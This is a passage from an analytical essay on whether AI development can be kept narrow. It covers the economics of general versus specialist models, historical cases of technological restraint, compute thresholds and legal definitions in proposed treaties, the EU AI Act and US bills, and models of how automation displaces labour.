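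Solar power is a more useful example. For a long time it could not compete with coal on price. Governments subsidised it, talented people worked on it, and it became cheaper as manufacturers made more of it, until it could compete. Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same path. His reply works well because he accepts Mechanize's point that bans hold where substitutes exist, and concludes that people who want a ban should build the substitute first.

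Solar panels can replace a coal plant because both deliver the same electricity. Narrow AI can be an equally close substitute for general AI when a hospital wants tumours found on scans. It is a poor substitute when an employer wants to stop paying wages, because the employer must still pay any worker the tool needs.

Drago next points to the scarcity of talent. Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher about $1.5 billion after an offer of $1 billion failed. If so few people can advance the technology, their choices should affect what companies build and when. Drago suspects that Mechanize calls the outcome inevitable because it needs to recruit some of these researchers. Scarcity probably gives them more power over timing than over the final result, because a company that one researcher turns down can approach another, and because AI may take over more of the research.

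Finally, Drago expects that people whose jobs are at risk from automation will pay for AI that helps them stay competitive. Drago also expects the makers of these tools to get more feedback and improve faster, because individuals far outnumber employers. But Drago concedes that people who have already lost their income will be less able to pay, so this market has to grow before automation spreads widely.

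Drago wants developers to build personal models, cheap AI that small groups can run themselves, and powerful narrow systems, or "AlphaFold for everything". Only the narrow systems would help keep AI narrow. The personal models would be copies of powerful general models, and spreading AI among many small developers would make any limit on generality harder to monitor.

Even someone who accepts most of Mechanize's theory can care how the outcome comes about. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the theory, the self-described technodeterminist keller notes that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Aguirre wants humanity to wait until it can build AGI safely, so a twenty-year delay might give him most of what he wants.

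The premise about substitutes holds up best in this exchange, because both sides rely on it. The premise about timing holds fairly well where many rivals want the same thing, as they do in AI, but it is only a tendency. Whether the systems that replace workers have to be general depends on where the profits are and what each kind of system costs.

### Where the money lies

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett made the economic case for broad AI. They think automating ordinary work is worth far more than automating research, which the heads of AI companies often present as AI's greatest benefit.

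They begin with American labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that private and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. Extra machinery, buildings and other capital explain about half. American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on such capital and $1 trillion on research.

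Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when an input rises by 1%. They put labour's elasticity at about 0.6 and suggest that it is around five times that of research, which would be about 0.12. If those numbers held for large changes, doubling the workforce with AI would raise output by about 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling research would raise it by about 9% (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09). They calculate that even if research drove all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

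They add that automating research completely would require broad abilities anyway. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. They therefore expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace scientists.

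This is awkward for advocates of narrow AI, who tend to cite scientific progress as the main benefit their policy would keep. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a company that worked only on science would leave most of the money to its competitors.

Critics reply that AI research could be automated early, whatever happens in other sciences, because its workers are expensive, few regulations apply to it, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. They add that governments may value research in chips, cyberattacks and weapons for the power it brings, even if broad automation would add more to the economy. This would push countries towards very capable systems in a few fields, which might be narrow but would still be worrying.

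Another criticism is that economic value understates the worth of a cure. If a course of antibiotics costs $10 and saves someone's life, economic statistics record about $10. This seems right, so a government cannot use Erdil and Barnett's figures to judge which kind of AI would do people the most good. But companies earn the price, not the value of the life, so the criticism doesn't weaken their incentive to build general AI. Erdil and Barnett observe that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. That gives governments a good reason to pay for narrow medical AI, much as they paid for solar power.

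They also don't specify what kind of system would do this ordinary work. "Broad automation" could mean one general agent in every office or thousands of systems that are each good at one job.

### What each kind of system costs

Training a general model is very expensive, but the developer does it once and can spread the cost over all the model's uses. A specialist needs its own training but can be much smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. If training a specialist costs *T*, and each use saves *s* compared with paying for a general model, the specialist breaks even after *T*/*s* uses. For example, a specialist that costs $100,000 to train and saves one cent per use breaks even after ten million uses.

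*Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) tested this trade-off in computer vision. Small models trained on a single space could outperform general models that took four times as much computing to run, but every new space needed a new model.

Published estimates of the savings from small specialised models vary widely. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) put the cost of answering about 10,000 specialised questions a day at $8,400 a year with its own small model and $2.19 million with GPT-4o. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) estimated that 10,000 diagnostic cases would cost $72 with a small medical system, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would therefore save at most $56 a year, which might be less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

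The first comparison works out at 60 cents per question for GPT-4o, while the medical cases cost about one cent each with either general model. The questions in the first study were presumably much longer, and GPT-4o is an old model. Most of the saving comes from using a small model rather than a narrow one, and developers can make small general models too.

AI agents offer specialist models a larger market, because much of what an agent does is repetitive. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three agent programs sent to large ones. If all those requests originally cost the same, switching would cut the bill by between 36% and 68%. The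 large models would still handle the harder requests and account for at least four-fifths of the remaining bill. Specialist models could therefore succeed commercially without reducing the need for general ones.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that customers rarely need maximum breadth and should choose the model with the highest value of *P*/(*E* + *λC*), where *P* is performance in the chosen field, *E* is the model's lifetime energy use, *C* is its economic cost, and *λ* sets how much that cost counts. If *P* is 95 and *E* + *λC* is 10 for a general model, its value is 9.5. A specialist with a *P* of 90 and an *E* + *λC* of 1 has a value of 90, so the customer should choose the specialist. This rule is sensible for sorting emails, but in medicine or law, five extra correct answers in a hundred may be worth far more than the cost of running the model. The paper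 requires expert-level performance first, but customers may still pay for a model that exceeds it.

A cheap specialised model may also have been trained mostly on general data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that developers get better results when they mix a field's own data into pretraining than when they fine-tune a general model afterwards. This held in three fields, including symbolic music and mathematical proofs. The paper presents the method as a step towards models that are specialised from the start, but most of the training data was still general, with as little as 1% to 5% coming from the field.

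### Companies that tried to specialise

*Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) concludes that specialised language models now consistently beat general ones in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The experience of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, suggests otherwise. Sacra's investor research report *Glean for law* says that general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat Harvey's own legal model on Harvey's own test of legal work, and that Harvey switched to combining other companies' models. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) then reported a new top score for GPT-5, though the comparison showed only OpenAI's models.

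Specialised training still helped in law, but as an addition to a general model. Blockchain News reported that GLM-5.1, a general-purpose model, met every requirement on 5.9% of tasks before further legal training and 12.6% after it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max reached 13.2%. Unlike Harvey, OpenEvidence, which provides medical answers to doctors, built its own smaller models. Microsoft has both a general flagship model and a range of specialist models.

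A company whose specialist legal model beats this year's general models may have to retrain it to beat next year's, while general developers improve at law as a by-product of work they were doing anyway. The general developers' advantage seems likely to last in language-based work, but it hardly exists in protein structure, where the best chatbots perform far worse than specialist models. Without intervention, the market will probably keep producing both kinds of system, with specialist models replacing general ones in particular jobs but not removing the reason to build them.

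### Technologies that people left alone

If the market doesn't keep AI narrow, people would have to do it deliberately. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real exception to their theory. But they argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, was puzzled that nobody appeared to have tried cloning a person, even though many countries had never banned it and scientists had first cloned human embryos in 2013. Researchers had wanted cloned embryos mainly as a source of stem cells that a patient's body would accept. After 2007 they could make similar cells from human skin, without eggs or embryos, which met part of the demand for cloning. This fits Mechanize's claim about substitutes.

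Cloning is also extremely difficult. Futurism reports that producing two cloned macaques took 417 eggs and 63 surrogate mothers, and DW reports that a later attempt with rhesus monkeys led to one live birth from 484 embryos. Le Page (2024), in *Does the birth of a cloned monkey mean we could now clone people?*, adds that cloning an adult human may be impossible. Because cloning is so hard and offers so little profit, a ban on it is weak evidence that people could resist building general AI.

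The taboo on human cloning may yet face a better test. In 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies, according to an extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Silicon Canals notes that the company categorically denies this. If investors came to see human clones as a source of replacement organs, cloning would offer a benefit that many people badly want.

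Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they bring immediate power. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. This is far more restraint than Mechanize's account suggests. But some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons, and the states that kept their own weapons were enough to make nuclear war a permanent danger. Restraint by most countries would likewise help little if one AGI could threaten everyone.

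People sometimes give up very large benefits too. In vaccine challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that using these trials against COVID-19 would have saved between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. These estimates are very rough, and ordinary trials were a slower substitute. Still, the case is evidence that people don't always pursue large, quick gains. AI Impacts attributes this partly to ethics boards, which are blamed for harm to volunteers but not for deaths caused by delay. The group's *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* concludes that strong social norms can hold back valuable technologies, though governments and companies may break those norms if they can do so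 in secret.

The table compares four cases. The entries on substitutes and secrecy are rough judgements.

| Technology | Close substitute | Who could build it | Could they hide it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas and other sources | Large companies and states | No | Some countries gave it up |
| Human cloning | Yes for stem cells, no for making a person | A few laboratories | Perhaps | No confirmed case |
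| Nuclear weapons | None, except an ally's weapons | States | Only partly | Most programmes ended, but several states kept their weapons |
| Strong encryption | None | Any good programmer | Yes | US restrictions collapsed |

### What would make a separation stable

General AI resembles encryption in ways that make it harder to restrain. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, might never pay off, and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies, however, can sell each improvement as they make it, so a separation between narrow and general AI would need other conditions that favour restraint.

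Close substitutes would do the most to keep the separation in place, because everyone would give up less by forgoing general AI. Narrow AI already provides them for predicting protein structures and reading scans, and public money could help develop them in other fields with good data. A narrow substitute would be much harder to find for an assistant that works across a company's contracts, accounts and software. A rule that banned only AGI and allowed today's general models would leave customers with a far closer substitute than a rule that banned both.

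The number of developers matters because each one has to be persuaded or stopped. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, since few countries lead in innovation but many can copy a design that works. It is too late to prevent ordinary general models, which researchers around the world already download and retrain. Prevention is more promising for systems well beyond today's while only a few companies can afford to build them, though falling costs would allow more companies to do so.

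Rivals also need to be able to detect cheating. Suppose a company could make an extra $10 billion by secretly training a forbidden model, but would pay a $20 billion penalty if it were caught. It would profit on average if the chance of detection was below 50%. A large data centre is easy to spot, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether the computers inside are training a protein model or a general one. Nor can an outsider tell from a product that discusses only medicine whether the model behind it is narrow.

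An agreement among rivals would remove much of the pressure to cheat, since a company or country that stops alone mostly loses business to the others. Fear may push governments toward such an agreement. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other states may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they come to see American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. A country could keep that promise and still build AGI, because the promise covers only how it uses AI. An agreement to keep AI narrow would require governments to give up AGI itself, and each would want proof that the others had done the same.

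## Whether law can draw the line

Governments that agreed to keep AI narrow would need a rule for telling permitted systems from forbidden ones. Existing laws and proposals use three kinds of test: how much computing went into training a model, how many tasks the model can do, and what its developer intends it for. Most combine these tests because each one, used alone, classifies some systems in ways that look plainly wrong.

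### Limits on training compute

One of the strictest compute tests comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, show officials all the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

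Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Developers can estimate the number of training operations in advance, and a numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". The draft's precedents include a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Large training runs are also fairly hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

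The ban would start below the training compute of the best models of its time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit would still allow general-purpose models. GPT-3 took only about 3×10²³ FLOP, and it could write, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers could still train chatbots of that size if the inspectors approved. The treaty restricts training compute as a means of preventing superintelligence.

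Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes much higher caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cap on running a model allows the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit and about ten times what the largest models had used when he wrote. He treats it as a backstop and relies on liability and licensing to deal with risky systems below it.

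### The European test of breadth

Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer puts the model on the market, so a company can't avoid it by selling a general model as a medical one. But it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or when two tasks are distinct. For example, reading a chest X-ray and reading a brain scan could count as one task or two.

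In July 2025 the European Commission tried to make this easier to apply with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. By their "indicative criterion", described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computing needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large data set. The Commission's experts checked the figure against eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, which had taken 7.5×10²² to 6.5×10²³ FLOP to train.

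The criterion emphasises language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A model above the figure still falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' examples include large models built only to transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or model the weather. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it is below the figure.

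The choice of 10²³ was a matter of judgement. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the Commission raised the figure tenfold from the 10²² proposed in its working paper earlier that year. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, another law firm's summary.

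A rough test may be good enough for Europe's purposes. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, providers of general-purpose models have to meet documentation and transparency requirements, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk, which can include any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same definition decided which models were legal, a company whose model met it would lose its product instead of having more paperwork, and would have far more reason to dispute what a distinct task is.

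### Exceptions for particular uses

The MIRI draft allows exceptions based on intended use. Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body "may authorize" exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make approval the default for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

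Driverless cars would get no automatic exemption, even though the draft names them. Their makers would need a favourable decision from the technical body, and either the United States or China could veto it, because they would be the first members of the council that oversees the body. The council appoints the Director-General and can recall them. The article gives no criteria for "safe", so a company could not tell in advance whether its model would qualify, and a government could block an exception just to hold back a foreign competitor.

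Medical developers would have a further problem, because officials reviewing a run above 10²² FLOP would need supervised access to all the training data, which might include patient records. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, but many hospitals would probably still be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see their files.

The draft's research rules also depend on purpose. Article VIII would restrict work that makes general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. It would encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

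That proviso would be very hard to apply. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about translating between languages. An official reading the paper then could reasonably have classed it as application-specific. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. The draft would let a research division revise its categories and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. This might catch some cases early, but reclassifying a method does little good once it is public.

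### Five systems under the three tests

Estimates of training compute exist, or are easy to make, for some well-known systems. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. Those cores could have done at most about 7.5×10²¹ operations in that time, and at a more typical 40% of full speed they would have done about 3×10²¹.

A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a model like Evo 2 as six operations per weight for each unit of training data. The largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives 6 × (4×10¹⁰) × (9.3×10¹²) ≈ 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

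The hospital assistant in the table is hypothetical. Its provider sells it only to hospitals, and it runs on gpt-oss-120B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit? | General-purpose under the EU definition? | Could its intended use earn an exception in the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 3×10²¹ (estimate) | No, and too small for monitoring | No | Needs none |
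| Evo 2, largest version | About 2.2×10²⁴ (estimate) | Yes | Probably not, since it generates DNA | Perhaps, as medical technology |
| Waymo's driving system | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not, though one part comes from a general model | Yes, as a self-driving vehicle |
| Hospital assistant | About 5×10²⁴ (estimate), plus any fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as medical technology |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, but probably above 10²⁵ | Almost certainly | Yes | No |

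Evo 2 could stay in use, but training a new model of the same size would require an exception, because the run would be more than twice the limit. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, would also have needed one, since its developers reported using 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article II of the draft, an unauthorised run above the limit is presumed to be an attempt to create superintelligence, even if a genomics laboratory is training a model that can only read and write DNA.

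The Director-General would also have a real decision to make about a model like Evo 2, which has already helped researchers design viruses. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, but another laboratory might include them. A large biological model can be narrow and still deserve close supervision, so requiring permission isn't absurd here, though the official reason would be wrong.

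The EU definition gives the best results in the table for someone who wants to keep AI narrow. The compute limit would ban a new Evo 2 but allow a new chatbot trained with 9×10²³ FLOP. A lenient official could allow the hospital assistant because its use is medical, even though the underlying model is general.

### Ways around the tests

Compute limits become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, and a limit set just below the compute used to train the best models of August 2025 would have allowed equally capable models by August 2026. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would fall within a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a little over four years.

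This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research as well as training. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing alone would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. The Director-General could also lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Distillation is another way around a compute limit, because a small model can learn from a large one and gain abilities that its own operation count doesn't reflect. The draft would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, so the technical body could leave distillation off the list, but nobody would check runs below that threshold. Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses a different gap, which is that some systems do better by using more computing on each problem after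 training. The cap would do little about a system that is both efficient and slow.

Regulators can't measure a model's breadth before training, and they would struggle to do so afterwards because trained refusals can hide some of its skills and no list of tests covers everything. The Commission therefore relies mainly on an indicative criterion based on two things it can check, the computing used in training and the type of output, and falls back on the wider definition in unusual cases. The fallback may become more important, because a model that operates machines or software without producing any language could be quite general and still not meet the criterion.

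A system's intended use can change the day after release. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the original provider's duties. This is sensible when there is a company to hold responsible, but it helps much less when an anonymous user downloads the weights and repurposes them.

The MIRI draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. By its own figures, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so they would reach the limit in 73 days. A cluster that small can escape routine monitoring, so someone could secretly retrain a model for ten weeks, and the coalition would have to rely on informants and intelligence agencies to find out. Ten weeks on so few chips might not achieve much with a model that has only ever learned to drive. The hospital assistant, however, would need no retraining, because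 its provider could change its instructions.

An exception would be much safer if it required a narrow model as well as an approved use. Article VIII already has a condition like this for research. The exceptions in Article IV do not, although the Director-General could presumably insist on one.

### Liability for what the tests miss

Aguirre's liability rules would leave much of the classification until something has gone wrong. He would treat building or operating a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in American law that also covers blasting with explosives. Liability would be strict, so a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable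 for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

Developers could avoid this regime by building safer systems. Ordinary liability, which usually requires proof of fault, would still apply to systems that are weak, passive or narrow, to models trained with well under a tenth of the computing cap, and to systems with strong safety guarantees. Aguirre counts a system as narrow here if its makers designed and trained it for a fixed, specified range of tasks. AlphaFold easily meets that definition. The hospital assistant would not, because OpenAI trained the underlying model for almost everything, but it might escape strict liability as a passive system if it only answered questions.

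Liability has a practical advantage over a ban. A company usually knows more than a regulator about what its model can do, and these rules would give it a financial reason to find out more and to choose a narrower design where one would do. Insurers would have a reason to check. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability deters less for the largest risks. Aguirre's compute caps are meant to cover those cases, but a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP still allows a great deal of computation.

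### The American bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, and none had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. They target danger from the most advanced models, and a general-purpose model that passed its evaluations could be sold.

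The FRONTIER Act has the clearest compute test. The original bill, announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that an earlier proposal relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained the most advanced models without any duties under it. Under the July bill, basic duties would begin on the day a company crossed the compute threshold. Heavier duties would depend on revenue or spending on AI, and the top tier would contain roughly five companies. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version, which would set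 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's announcement of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December, is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as setting safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence". Both descriptions refer to how advanced a model is without specifying how many kinds of work it can do.

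A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would exempt nearly all narrow AI. Evo 2 used only about 2% of that amount, and AlphaFold 2 used far less. But the threshold would also exempt the hospital assistant and many other general-purpose models, so it could not separate narrow AI from general AI.

The bills also differ from one another, and from earlier proposals, in who could move such a line. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that Congress can put a basic definition in a statute and let an agency update the technical details. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that the July bill would let a new under secretary *increase* the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Raising them would spare smaller companies as large training runs became common, but more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute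 threshold. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would have required a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition. That requirement would have protected companies from an overreaching agency, but it would have made updates slow.

The SAFE AI Act contains the provision closest to what Aguirre wants. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or how much computing and other inputs go into them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials could use these powers to slow progress towards AGI without first deciding which models count as general. The draft also shares some of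 Aguirre's approach to liability, since it would make developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, the computing needed to build a model of a given ability would fall to about a fifth in that time, and it could fall faster if AI takes over more of the research.

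## How narrow and general AI would displace labour differently

The treaties and bills proposed so far aim mainly to prevent catastrophe, but many people who want AI to stay narrow also worry about their jobs. Aguirre argues that tools would displace fewer workers than AGI. Whether he is right depends on what happens after a machine takes over part of a job.

### When a machine takes some of the tasks

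Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this approach to separate three effects of new technology. Machines take over tasks people used to do, which reduces demand for labour (displacement). The product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks appear that people do better than machines, which also raises demand for labour (reinstatement).

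Suppose a company employs 1,000 roof inspectors, who spend 60% of their time studying photographs for damage and the rest visiting houses and advising owners. A narrow image model can now do the photograph work at a tenth of the cost. An inspection that used to cost 1 unit now costs 0.46, of which 0.4 is for the human work and 0.06 is for the model. The effect on jobs depends on how many more inspections people buy at the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%.

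In general, if a machine takes a share *s* of the tasks at a relative cost *c*, the labour needed, as a fraction of the old level, is

(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*]^(−*e*).

The expression in square brackets is the new price. Raising it to the power −*e* gives the new number of inspections, and each one needs 1 − *s* times as much human work as before. With *e* = 0.5, customers buy 47% more inspections and the company needs 590 inspectors. With *e* = 1 it needs 870, and with *e* = 1.5 it needs 1,280, more than it started with. The number of inspectors stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.18.

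The table shows how the result changes with the share of tasks the machine takes, again at a tenth of the human cost.

| Share of tasks automated | Labour needed, *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrow AI can either cut or raise employment in a job. In the right-hand column, a machine does 90% of the work, yet there are more jobs than before because each extra inspection still needs a person for the remaining 10%. Once the machine can do that part too, extra demand creates no more work for people. The last few human tasks therefore affect employment far out of proportion to the time they take.

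The formula assumes fixed wages and a price equal to the cost. If the company kept the savings as profit instead, it would sell no more inspections and would need only 400 inspectors at any elasticity. Demand also can't stay highly elastic indefinitely, because each house has only one roof to inspect. And the formula covers only one occupation. With *e* = 0.5, customers spend about a third less on inspections, and they will spend that money on something else. The 410 inspectors who lost their jobs might find work there, unless a machine can do that work too.

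### Following workers into new tasks

The main difference between narrow and general AI for workers is that a general system could also do some of the work in the occupations they move to. Suppose the inspection company starts selling advice on protecting houses from storms, and the new business needs 300 people. The damage-spotting model can't do this work, so 300 of the former inspectors may get jobs. A general system that could already do 60% of the advisory work would cut the number of jobs to 120 if demand stayed the same, and it could then do the same in the next occupation they tried.

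Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Someone predicting the effects of automation in 1940 would have identified the jobs at risk but missed most of the new ones. This history is a less reliable guide to the effects of AGI, which could do most new cognitive tasks as soon as people invented them. People would keep the physical work that robots could not do and the work that customers wanted a person to do.

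Autor and Thompson consider the extreme case in which machines do everything better and more cheaply. Labour would no longer be scarce, though beachfront houses still would be, and most people would have nothing to sell. Labour now receives roughly 60% of the value that industrialised economies produce. To hedge against losing that income, they would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050.

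A good objection is that a collection of narrow systems could take over workers' new jobs as quickly as a general one. Drexler's AI services, which build new services on request, could produce a storm-advice program soon after the storm-advice business appeared. An inspector who lost both jobs would be no better off for having been replaced by two specialised programs instead of one general model.

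I think this objection is right in principle, but narrow systems would usually arrive later. A new task has few past examples to train on, and it may at first be too rare to repay the cost of a dedicated system. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) point out that companies can now adapt a shared general-purpose model to many tasks with little extra training, instead of developing costly systems of their own.

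Keeping AI narrow would give workers time to move to new occupations. If building a narrow system for an occupation took five years and people could retrain for it in one, they would have four years of work before the system could replace them. If building it took six months, there would be little point in retraining. The time workers had would probably shrink as AI did more of the building, and a collection of services that could learn any new task within days would have nearly the same effect on jobs as AGI.

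### Why it matters which tasks go

The formula holds wages fixed, so it leaves out automation's effect on pay. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, but their employment grew by 175%.

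Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder tracking and pricing work and left mostly counting and stocking, so more people could do the job and competition held down their pay.

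They looked for the same pattern in 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring the expertise a task requires by the amount of specialised vocabulary in its description. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Falling requirements were associated with lower wages and higher employment. The vocabulary measure is indirect, and other changes must also have affected the clerks. Online shopping, for example, created a lot of stock to count. Still, the pattern across so many occupations is good evidence that the kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks.

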